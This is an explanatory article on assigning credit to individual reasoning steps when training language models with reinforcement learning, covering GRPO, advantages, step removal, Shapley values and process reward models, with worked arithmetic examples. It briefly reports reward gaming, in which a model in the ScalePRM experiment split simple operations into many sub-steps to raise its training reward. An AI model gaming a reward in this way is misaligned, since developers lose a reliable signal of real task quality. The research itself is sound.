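# Assigning credit to single reasoning steps in language models: step removal, value estimation and process reward models

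## Why one reward for a whole solution leaves the steps unscored

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions earned a reward that arrives only at the end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving scores. It matters for large language models because developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to reason. The model writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers, and each solution receives a single number as its reward, based on whether it ends correctly. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for grade-school arithmetic and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

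### Policy, rollout, value and advantage

A small problem is enough to set out the vocabulary. Pens cost 3 dollars each, and every fourth pen is free. What do 12 pens cost? A model writes:

1. Let me think this through.
2. 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so 3 pens are free.
3. 12 − 3 = 9, so there are 9 pens to pay for.
4. 9 × 3 = 27, so the answer is 27 dollars.

The policy π is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. A rollout is a full solution, or the continuation of a partial one, sampled from the policy. The outcome reward R is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the rollout above gets 1, and a rollout that leaves out the offer and ends with 36 gets 0. A step is a contiguous piece of the reasoning that receives one score. Here, each of the four numbered lines is a step.

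Call the problem plus everything written so far the state, s. The value V(s) is the expected outcome reward if the policy carries on from s. With a reward of 0 or 1, that is just the probability of ending up right. Suppose this model solves the pen problem in a quarter of its attempts. Then the value before it has written anything is 0.25. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the model takes one particular action a at s, say writing line 2, and then carries on as usual. The advantage compares the two:

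A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same point.

Text generation makes Q unusually simple. When a robot pushes a cup, the cup may slide or tip over, and Q has to average over both. When a model writes a line, only one thing can happen: the text gets longer by that line. No reward arrives before the end either. The expected reward after writing the line is therefore the value of the longer text, Q(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁), which gives the form that Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, use:

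A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. For the last step, the value after it is the reward itself. The rule holds for a single token and for a whole line, because the token-by-token differences inside a line cancel one another and leave only the two ends. With invented but plausible values, the pen solution looks like this:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
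|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Let me think this through. | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. 3 pens are free. | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| 3. 9 pens to pay for. | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 4. The answer is 27. | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The advantages add up to 0.75, the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.25. Most of the gain comes from line 2, where the model notices the offer. Similarly, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset had little or no advantage over the step before. The advantages also depend on the policy. A stronger model that never misses the offer would have a starting value near 1, so the same line 2 would have an advantage close to zero.

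### The update, and what GRPO puts into it

Policy-gradient methods, the usual family of training algorithms here, change the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Training starts by sampling solutions. For each token, it computes the parameter change that would make that token more likely in its context, then multiplies that change by the token's advantage. It adds up the results and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while tokens with zero advantage contribute nothing to the update.

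The formula needs an advantage for every token, and a training run has only the final rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, fills the gap cheaply. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight rollouts of the pen problem, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

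GRPO then gives that number to every token of the rollout, which is called uniform credit. "Let me think this through" gets +1.73, and so does the line that spots the free pens. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that uniform credit follows from two features of the set-up. No reward arrives before the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every position, and the algorithm computes one group mean for all positions. A token's advantage therefore doesn't depend on its position. Their derivation leaves out the division by the standard deviation, but that division only changes the size of the number, which is still the same for every token. They also point out that the advantages in a group sum to zero (here 2 × 1.73 against 6 × 0.58), and that a group in which all eight rollouts succeed, or all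 eight fail, contributes no gradient.

Two other algorithms, PPO and DAPO, also appear often in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, clips the update so that no token's probability moves too far at once. It computes advantages using a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict value. *DAPO* (2025) introduces an algorithm of the same name that keeps GRPO's advantage but raises the upper clipping limit, discards groups that are all correct or all wrong, averages the loss over all tokens instead of first within each solution, and penalises overlong answers gradually.

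Only PPO, of the three methods, can give different credit to two tokens in the same solution. To do this it requires a critic, which is typically about as large as the policy, and GRPO was designed to avoid the extra memory and compute.

### The two errors of uniform credit

Suppose one of the two correct rollouts begins "12 × 3 = 36, so the pens cost 36 dollars", then notices the offer, starts again and ends at 27. The false start gets +1.73 like every other step, and the update makes it more likely. Now suppose one of the six failures correctly finds the 3 free pens and the 9 to pay for, then writes 9 × 3 = 28. The two correct steps get −0.58 along with the mistake, and the update makes them less likely. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that use outside tools, where uniform credit reinforces a tool call whenever the solution ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed,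 and penalises a correct earlier part of the solution whenever a later tool call spoils the answer.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the first of these complaints in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he described training on one reward for a whole solution as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and training then makes all of them more likely.

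*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how often the two errors occur in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a separate verdict on each step. In solutions with a correct answer, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2 percent) were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9 percent of the steps were correct, but uniform credit discouraged them along with the rest.

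Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the earliest mistake in 3,400 solutions by open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing at least one wrong step was 3.5 percent on the grade-school set GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The share rose from easy to hard problems for every model in the sample. These are shares of solutions, not steps, so they are not directly comparable with the 18.2 percent above, and newer models will have different rates.

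Uniform credit mostly adds noise and does not push the model in the wrong direction on average. A quarter of the rollouts that start with the opening line of the pen solution succeed, so before the division by the standard deviation, that line gets +0.75 a quarter of the time and −0.25 the rest. The average is zero, which is the line's true advantage. For later tokens, the average credit is off by the amount the value had already changed before the token, but that amount is the same for every token the model could have written there, so it cancels in the expected gradient. GRPO does have a separate bias, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note, because each rollout's reward is included in the mean used as its own baseline.

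The noise is hard to average away, though. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question over the whole of training, and rollouts diverge after a few words, so a particular line late in a solution may appear only once. The noise therefore has to be averaged across similar lines in different problems. Zhang thinks this works tolerably for single solutions, where few decisions are critical, but breaks down for agents that act over 10 to 100 or more turns. GRPO's good results on mathematics are consistent with the claim about single solutions. Whether finer credit trains a better model is a separate empirical question.

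Averaging does not remove every kind of bad step. If a model gives a false reason for a line but still reaches the correct answer as often as it would with a sound one, the false reason has an advantage of exactly zero. Training on an outcome reward therefore does not discourage it, however precisely the reward is divided among the steps. *FAPO* (2025) calls such solutions flawed positives and reports that they persist throughout training, serving as shortcuts to correct answers early on and possibly holding the model back later by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. "Bad step" can therefore mean a step that lowers the chance of success or a step that is incorrect, and a score for one need not detect the other.

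### Cutting a solution into steps

Scoring steps requires deciding where each one begins and ends. The pen solution was clearly divided into four lines, but models often write solutions with less clear divisions.

The most common method is to start a new step at each line break or after a full stop. *PDCR* (2026) describes this as the lightweight choice that works with any model. It contrasts this with fine-tuning a model to write explicit tags such as "Step 1:", which makes the steps trivial to separate but needs an extra stage of training. Rules based on line breaks and punctuation soon need exceptions. For GSM8K, Kazemnejad and colleagues split only at line breaks. For MATH, they split at line breaks and punctuation, avoided splitting inside formulas, and then tried to divide any step longer than 100 characters at a logical break such as an equals sign.

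Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, use pattern matching to find arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and sentence boundaries, and keep at most ten spans per solution. Other researchers cut at words like "Wait" and "But", or where the model's next-token distribution is spread widely (high entropy). *RREDCoT* (2026) objects that keywords reflect human ideas of where a thought ends, and that high entropy may only mean the model is choosing between synonyms. It splits the text at generic breaks such as newlines, then merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest entropy. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, instead prompt the model to mark the end of each thought as it writes, so the text doesn't need to be parsed afterwards.

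None of these defines a step, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) finds that the field lacks a principled definition. Even the simplest rule, splitting at double line breaks, gives uneven results. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions used double line breaks so often that the pieces were logically incomplete, while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph. They removed all the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones before the experts began.

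The scores depend on where the solution is divided into steps. Lines 2 and 3 of the pen solution have advantages of +0.50 and +0.15 as separate steps, and +0.65 as one merged step. The total stays the same, and *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) uses this to argue for scoring whole steps rather than tokens, whose individual credits shift with spelling and punctuation. But the average per step and the ranking of steps change. An awkwardly placed boundary distorts the scores more. If a step ends after "12 ÷ 4 =", nearly all of line 2's advantage may fall on that fragment, because it already contains the choice to count the free pens. A judge has little basis for marking the fragment right or wrong, and the survey reports that valid partial steps get poor marks for this reason. If "12 ÷ 4 = 3" and "so 3 pens are free" are separate steps,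 deleting either one leaves the 3 on the page, so both can look unnecessary.

A model can also learn to exploit how a solution is divided into steps. In an experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 percent of the reward came from the correctness of the steps and 60 percent from a judgment of the whole solution. The model learned to break simple operations into many small sub-steps, which raised its training reward, but this reward design gave the lowest test accuracy of those compared.

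Once a solution has been divided into steps, there are three main ways to score them. Step removal deletes or masks one step, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Value estimation measures how much a step changes the policy's chance of success, usually by sampling continuations from just before and just after the step. A process reward model is trained separately to score each step of a solution.

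## What each score measures, worked on one solution

These three methods measure different things, so a step can score high under one and near zero under another even when both are working correctly.

An invented example shows how far apart the scores can be. An egg tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs. How many eggs do 3 full trays hold? A model writes:

1. There are 3 trays, and each has 4 rows of 6 eggs.
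2. 6 × 4 = 24, so each tray holds 24 eggs.
3. 24 × 3 = 62, so there are 62 eggs.
4. Let me check that. 20 × 3 = 60 and 4 × 3 = 12, so 24 × 3 is 72, not 62.
5. The total is 72.

The model then answers 72, which is right, so the outcome reward is 1. Step 1 only restates the problem. Step 3 contains an arithmetic error, and step 4 corrects it.

### Three formulas

For step removal, let x be the problem, r the full reasoning, a the answer the model gave, and r₋ₖ the reasoning with step k deleted or masked. The score is the answer-probability drop:

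removal score of step k = log P(a | x, r) − log P(a | x, r₋ₖ)

The steps after k stay as the model first wrote them. (Khandoga and colleagues subtract the other way round, so in their tables a more negative drop means a more important step.) Suppose the probability of the answer 72 is 0.98 with the full text, 0.96 without step 4 and 0.97 without step 5. With natural logarithms, step 4 scores 0.021 and step 5 scores 0.010. These scores are close to the falls in the probability itself, 0.02 and 0.01, because the probabilities are near 1. The rest of the example uses plain probabilities because they are easier to add up.

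Value estimation scores each step by its advantage, V(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). Unlike the removal score, the advantage doesn't depend on what the model wrote after that step.

A process reward model estimates a correctness label cₖ, which is 1 if step k is correct given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which evaluate the current step, from value models, which predict how the solution will end.

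Suppose this model solves the egg problem in 60 percent of its attempts, and that its chance of success then changes as follows:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. 6 × 4 = 24 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 1 |
| 3. 24 × 3 = 62 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 4. Check, giving 72 | 0.50 | 0.95 | +0.45 | 1 |
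| 5. The total is 72 | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 1 |

### Correct steps and useful steps

Step 1 is correct, but its advantage is zero. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that correctness alone does not determine how much credit a step deserves. Here, steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 all have the label 1, but their advantages range from 0 to +0.45.

The label and the advantage both indicate an error at step 3. But the value after the error is still 0.50, because this model often corrects its mistakes. Correctness labels based on values can therefore miss the error. In their first attempt at a process reward model, the Qwen team (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues) sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. That rule would label step 3, "24 × 3 = 62", correct with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6 percent.

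Step 4 has the largest advantage only because it corrects the multiplication error in step 3. Together, the two steps raise the value from 0.80 to 0.95, a gain of 0.15.

As in the pen problem, the advantages of the whole solution sum to the final value minus the starting value:

0 + 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40

This makes exact advantages hard to inflate. Restating the problem a second time would add nothing if it left the value unchanged, and making an error and then fixing it adds no more to the total than going directly from 0.80 to 0.95. Correctness labels have no such limit, so a second restatement would raise their sum from 4 to 5.

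### Steps that repeat each other

Step 4 has by far the largest advantage, but its removal score is only 0.02. Steps 4 and 5 both contain the 72, so when either one is removed, the model can still copy it from the other. Removing both lowers the probability of 72 by 0.68, to 0.30, while the drops from removing each step separately add up to 0.03.

The separate drops can also add up to more than the joint drop. Suppose a different solution has two indispensable steps. Removing either one lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.10, and removing both lowers it to 0.05. Each separate drop is 0.88, nearly as large as the joint drop of 0.93, so the two sum to 1.76.

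*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) calls the first problem "mutual masking" and describes it for whole rollouts. When several rollouts follow the same line of reasoning, removing any one of them from the group changes little because the others remain. The same thing happens with steps, and reasoning models often repeat themselves.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, deleted single steps from correct solutions written by four reasoning models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, deleting a step changed the answer in 80 of 8,507 cases, or 0.9 percent. On GSM8K, it changed the answer in 125 of 3,042 cases, or 4.1 percent. The share was at most 8.9 percent for every combination of model and dataset.

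This doesn't mean that more than 90 percent of the steps could be removed at once. A step can have a low removal score because another step contains the same result, or because the model could have answered without any of the text. Zhai and colleagues found signs of both. They cut solutions short and forced the model to answer immediately. For six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the first step alone was enough in at least half of the correct solutions, which suggests that the models often needed little of what they wrote. But for the model QwQ-32B, the last 5 percent of a solution was also always enough by itself, which would be expected if the closing steps restated the result.

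Removing all the reasoning helps distinguish the two explanations. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report that the model Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 96 percent when it could reason first. Yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. The model needed the reasoning but hardly any single sentence of it, which is the pattern of steps 4 and 5 on a much larger scale. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the content of the individual steps is arbitrary, but steps that repeated each other's content would produce the same numbers.

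They consider redundancy and try to rule it out for other models with a calculation. If a solution contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one step can break at most 1/k of them, so they expect the share of necessary steps to be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4 on a sentiment task, that share was 0.1 percent. They infer that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, reject that as absurd, and conclude that the reasoning is decorative. But their inequality gives at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring the share down to zero, as steps 4 and 5 show. GPT-5.4's reasoning on that task may well be decorative, but this calculation doesn't establish it.

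Repetition may also affect the scores in Khandoga and colleagues' worked example about a buffet where a guest avoids mango. The calculation that produces the answer, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, has the lowest score of the nine spans. They explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. But the next line also repeats the 28, so the answer stays in the text when the calculation is masked. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the highest-scoring span computes a 6 that also appears again two lines later.

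### Support for a wrong answer

A removal score measures how much a step raises the probability of the answer the model gave, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the model had stopped after step 3 and answered 62, with a probability of 0.65, and that without step 3 the probability of 62 would have been 0.01. Step 3, the error, would then have a removal score of log(0.65 / 0.01), about 4.2, far higher than any score in the original solution. The score would be accurate, since the answer 62 does depend on step 3.

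Khandoga and colleagues found nearly the same average importance for spans in correct and incorrect solutions, 221 and 235 on their scale. They conclude that the method mainly measures which spans connect to the answer, and that a span can be critical to a wrong answer. A high removal score therefore isn't evidence that a step is good unless something else, such as the outcome reward, determines whether the credit is positive or negative.

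Scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of the solution's own answer would change this. In the solution that ends in 62, removing the incorrect step 3 would probably make the correct answer, 72, more likely, so the step would get a negative score. For solutions that end correctly, both versions give the same scores.

### The comparison inside each score

Zhang's survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a general formula for credit that brings these differences together. In slightly simplified notation, the credit of a step a is

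Δ(q; ρ) = E[ R(solution with a) − R(solution with a′) ]

Both solutions start from the same state. The alternative step a′ comes from a reference distribution q, which whoever computes the credit has to choose. ρ covers everything that happens next: who writes the continuation, how far it runs, how the result is graded, and how the comparison handles randomness. Zhang insists that different choices of q and ρ "define different quantities", so two people who compute "the credit" of step 4 with different choices are estimating different numbers.

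| Score | Alternative to the step | What follows it | What the score reads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | A gap or a placeholder | The original later text | Probability of the answer given |
| Advantage | Whatever the policy would usually write there | A new continuation by the policy | Chance of a correct answer |
| Correctness label | None | Nothing | Whether the step is valid |

The advantage fits the formula exactly, with q equal to the policy. Step removal fits if R is the log-probability of the answer and the continuation rule is to copy the old text. A correctness label doesn't fit, because it involves no alternative. Zhang still counts process reward models as a form of credit assignment, because their scores divide up the reward in training. This use doesn't make a correctness label a measure of contribution, and Zhang treats such scores as proxies unless someone has checked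 them against what happens when a step changes.

In the egg problem, two scores for the same text after step 3 differ only in the continuation rule. The value is 0.50 when the model can keep reasoning, but the probability of 72 is 0.30 if it has to answer at once. When the model can continue, it sometimes checks its work and finds the error, so it is less likely to repeat the 62.

The continuation can also come from a different model. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines a step's reward as the change in the chance of success of a separate "prover" policy. If the policy in training restates the question, a capable prover is as likely to succeed after the restatement as before it, so the step's reward is zero. In the egg example, a capable prover would probably also recover from "24 × 3 = 62" nearly every time, so the advantage of step 3 would shrink from −0.30 towards zero, although its correctness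 label would still be 0. A very weak prover would also give most steps a reward near zero, because it would fail from almost any point.

Published results on step removal differ widely, so these details are worth checking. Zhai and colleagues found that none of 698 steps by DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K was individually necessary, and that only 4.4 percent of steps were necessary for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it. Basu and Chakraborty report that 91.3 percent of steps were necessary on the same dataset for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The two studies used different models and different rules for dividing the text into steps. Neither paper explains the gap, and a percentage of "necessary steps" means little without the full procedure used to measure it.

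### Shapley values: sharing credit between steps

The standard way to divide credit that several steps share is the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the steps, and the payoff is the probability of the answer. A step's Shapley value is how much adding it raises that probability, averaged over every possible order of adding the steps one at a time.

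For steps 4 and 5, with steps 1 to 3 always in place, this takes four probabilities:

| Text on the page | Probability of 72 |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–3 | 0.30 |
| Steps 1–3 and 4 | 0.97 |
| Steps 1–3 and 5 | 0.96 |
| All five steps | 0.98 |

Step 4 raises the probability by 0.97 − 0.30 = 0.67 if it is added first, but by only 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02 if it is added second, for an average of 0.345. Step 5 adds 0.66 if it goes first and 0.01 if it goes second, for an average of 0.335. The two averages sum to 0.68, which is the drop in probability when both steps are removed. That drop did not show up in the separate removal scores.

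For n steps, with v(S) as the payoff when only the steps in S are on the page, the formula is

φₖ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other steps, including the empty set. This is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the total payoff. Two steps that contribute equally to every set get equal credit. A step that never changes the payoff gets nothing. And if the payoff is a weighted sum of two others, so are the credits.

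The nearly equal split makes sense for the written solution, since either step is enough to support the answer. It's less convincing as an account of how the model reached that answer. The model worked out the total of 72 in step 4 and only repeated it in step 5, but the average includes an order in which step 5 comes first, as if the model had known the total before working it out. Bao and colleagues prove that if only the written order counts, the Shapley formula reduces to the payoff after each step minus the payoff before it. That gives step 4 a credit of 0.67 and step 5 only 0.01.

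If the payoff is the policy's value instead of the probability of an immediate answer, the same formula gives the advantages, +0.45 and +0.05. An advantage is therefore a version of the Shapley value that keeps the steps in a fixed order. The credits still add up, and a step that changes nothing still gets zero, but two steps that support the answer equally well no longer get equal credit. The fixed-order version seems better for training, because the update should reinforce the step that found the answer. The Shapley value, which averages over orders, is more useful for finding out which parts of a finished solution support its answer.

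The averaged version also takes a lot of computation. Each step can be kept or removed, so n steps form 2ⁿ different sets, and the exact formula uses the payoff of every one. A set's payoff generally can't be worked out from those of smaller sets; for example, the 0.30, 0.96 and 0.97 above don't determine the 0.98. Five steps need 32 evaluations and ten need 1,024. The solutions that Zhai and colleagues collected on MATH-500 averaged between about 21 and 62 steps, depending on the model, and a single 21-step solution needs about 2 million evaluations.

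### SCAR and other approximations

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to train language models from human feedback. In this training, a reward model that has learned human preferences gives each finished response one score. SCAR divides the response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The payoff of a set of units is the reward model's score for the response with all other units blanked out. The language model receives each unit's Shapley value as a reward at the end of that unit. In one film review, the word "moving" gets +4.0 and the "sit" in "disturbing to sit through" gets −1.8.

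To avoid evaluating all 2ⁿ sets, SCAR arranges the units in nested groups, using the grammar of the sentence where possible. It then computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The calculation tries different combinations within a unit's own group but includes or leaves out each of the other groups as a block, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of n.

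Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on film reviews, summaries and instruction following, with policies of up to 7 billion parameters. On summaries, SCAR's average reward was 4.35, compared with 1.60 for training with a single reward at the end. A separate language model chose SCAR's summaries 61.2 percent of the time. Those choices are better evidence of quality than the reward, which the training was designed to raise.

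None of these tasks was mathematics, and Cao and colleagues warn that SCAR may not suit rewards that depend only on a final answer. In the egg problem, an answer checker tests only the answer line, so blanking out any of the five steps leaves the reward at 1 as long as that line still reads 72, and the answer line would get all the credit. Using the probability of the answer as the payoff, as in the calculation above, avoids this because removing reasoning changes the probability.

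*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces actions instead of blanking them out. The replacements come from a baseline policy, which can be random, a fixed reference, or the policy itself, and the credits depend on that choice. Once a replacement leads to a different state, the method resamples the later actions. In a language model the state is the text so far, so replacing step 4 would mean resampling step 5 as well. The copy of the 72 in the original step 5 could then no longer hide step 4's contribution. The experiments used small reinforcement learning tasks, not language models.

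Bao and colleagues avoid both the 2ⁿ sets and the sampling. They turn each step into a vector and train a small network to predict from all the vectors whether the solution ends correctly. Then they replace every vector with a blank one, gradually move them all back to their real values, and add up, for each step, how strongly the prediction responds to its vector during the move. The resulting credits, including one for the problem statement, sum to the prediction for the real solution minus the prediction for the blank vectors.

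Bao and colleagues trained one process reward model on labels from this method and another on labels from differences between successive value predictions. On ProcessBench, the first had an F1 score of 50.2 and the second 35.5. This score combines how well a model finds the first error in flawed solutions with how well it recognises flawless ones. They attribute the gap to errors in the value predictions, which can reverse the sign of a small difference. A weakness of their own method is that its credits describe what the small network responds to, while the policy that wrote the solution may depend on other steps.

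## Scoring a step by removing it

Step removal needs no second network, because the policy that wrote the solution also supplies the probabilities used to score it. The idea comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell as the square covered each part. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied the same test to text by erasing words.

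Khandoga and colleagues apply the same test to reasoning steps. Their procedure is short, and they published statistics on its scores, so it is a good example of how the choices made in such a procedure affect the scores.

### From a finished solution to a score

The starting point is a problem x, the reasoning r that the model wrote, and its final answer a. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Divide the reasoning into at most ten spans by pattern matching.
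2. Compute the log-probability of the answer with all the reasoning in place.
3. Replace one span with padding tokens, exactly as many as the span had, and compute the log-probability of the same answer again.
4. Take the difference, put the span back, and repeat with the next one.

A padding token is a blank symbol that software normally uses to make the texts in a batch equally long. If a model doesn't have one, Khandoga and colleagues use its end-of-text token.

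Both log-probabilities come from teacher forcing. When a model generates text, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and continues from its own choice. In teacher forcing, the software supplies the tokens in advance and reads off the probability that the model gave to each one:

log P(a | x, r) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, r, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Suppose the answer 72 consists of two tokens, "7" and "2". If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.99, and gives "2" a probability of 0.99 after the "7", the whole answer has a probability of about 0.98. A single pass through the network produces both probabilities, because a language model makes a prediction at every position at once. No sampling is involved, so repeating the calculation gives the same score. Scoring ten spans takes eleven passes, one for the intact text and one for each masked version.

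The words after the masked step stay the same, but the network processes them again in every pass. Masking line 2 of the egg solution therefore also changes the network's internal representation of lines 3 to 5, and it can affect the answer through those changes.

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces SPRO, which compares each step of a solution with the steps at the same position in other solutions to the same problem. The mask in its "Masked Step Advantage" leaves out solutions that have no step at that position. Zhang lists SPRO among the step-removal methods and describes this advantage as the fall in the chance of success when a step is missing, but SPRO doesn't remove steps from a solution.

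### What to put in the gap

Khandoga and colleagues prefer padding to deletion because it keeps every later token in its original position and the solution at its original length, so neither a shift in position nor a change in length can explain a change in the answer's probability. They acknowledge, however, that models aren't pretrained on text with padding in the middle of a sentence. Deletion leaves only ordinary words, but it moves later tokens to earlier positions, and the next sentence may refer to something that was deleted.

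*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting a single sentence with three ways of replacing it. The first replacement was the filler "Let me think...", repeated and padded with dots to the original length. The second was a paraphrase by a different model, a useful control because it changes the words but keeps the content. The third kept the words but replaced the sentence's internal activations with their average over ten other contexts. For each version, the paper measured how often the model still reached the correct answer.

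The results correlated highly across the four interventions. However, in the vast majority of cases none of them made a meaningful difference, and agreement between outcomes that hardly vary is weak evidence. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to redundancy. They also took a finer, more informative measurement of how far each intervention shifted the activations of later sentences. Again the four agreed on which sentences caused large shifts, although deletion and filler generally caused larger shifts than the other two. The choice of replacement therefore seems to affect the size of the scores more than their order. None of the four used a run of padding tokens, so this doesn't settle whether Khandoga and colleagues' scores would agree with the rest.

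Another option is to replace the step with a wrong version. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds small random offsets to the numbers, so "24 × 3 is 72" might become "24 × 3 is 75". The sentence stays fluent, but the model now has a false number to follow, whereas deletion would only remove the number. A large effect therefore shows that the model follows the step, but not necessarily that it needed the step.

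Their method also deals with repetition. It cuts the solution off right after the step and makes the model answer at once, so a later copy of the result can't hide the step's contribution. To deal with earlier copies, it measures the effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers altered too. Let ΔP be the probability of the model's original answer with the true step minus its probability with the altered step. The True-Thinking Score is then

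TTS = ½ ( |ΔP, earlier steps intact| + |ΔP, earlier steps altered| )

In the egg problem, altering "The total is 72" in step 5 should have little effect while step 4 still contains the correct 72. If step 4 has a different number, 72 appears only in step 5, so the second term should be much larger.

Most steps score low. Zhao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on problems from the AIME competition and found a mean score of about 0.03, with 6.4 percent of steps above 0.3. Because the formula takes absolute values, a step that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it.

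### Spans or tokens, and whose answer

Khandoga and colleagues give two reasons for scoring spans instead of tokens. Masking each token separately would take 200 to 500 passes per solution, compared with 5 to 10 for spans. A single token such as "+" also means little outside a full step such as "23 + 45 = 68".

The method depends entirely on its span detector, whose patterns match arithmetic and so miss conditionals, loops and function calls in computer code. It also scores at most ten spans per solution. The published sample contains 13,737 spans from 1,467 solutions to grade-school problems, an average of 9.4, so at least a third of the solutions must have reached the limit. The reasoning chains that Nikankin and colleagues collected on harder problems averaged between 68 and 191 sentences, depending on the model and dataset, and ten spans would leave most of that text without a score.

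Another choice is which answer to score. Khandoga and colleagues use the model's own answer, while Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used the correct label, so a negative score in their work meant that the model did better without the word. For example, erasing "revelatory" from a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance" made the correct, negative verdict more likely.

For training, the correct answer is usually available, since the outcome reward depends on it. But teacher forcing scores only one exact string. The probability of "28" leaves out "28.0" and "twenty-eight", so it understates the certainty of a model that tends to write one of those. Scoring the model's own answer at least uses the form the model produced. Nikankin and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model write its answer five times and checking each one for mathematical equivalence. However, five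 attempts allow only six possible results, from none correct to all correct, so this method misses small effects.

### What 13,737 spans looked like

Khandoga and colleagues sorted the spans by how much the log-probability of the answer changed when they masked each one:

| Change in log-probability | Label | Spans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −500 | Critical | 1,500 | 10.9% |
| −500 to −200 | Important | 4,176 | 30.4% |
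| −200 to −50 | Moderate | 6,231 | 45.4% |
| −50 to 0 | Low | 1,349 | 9.8% |
| Above 0 | Distractor | 481 | 3.5% |

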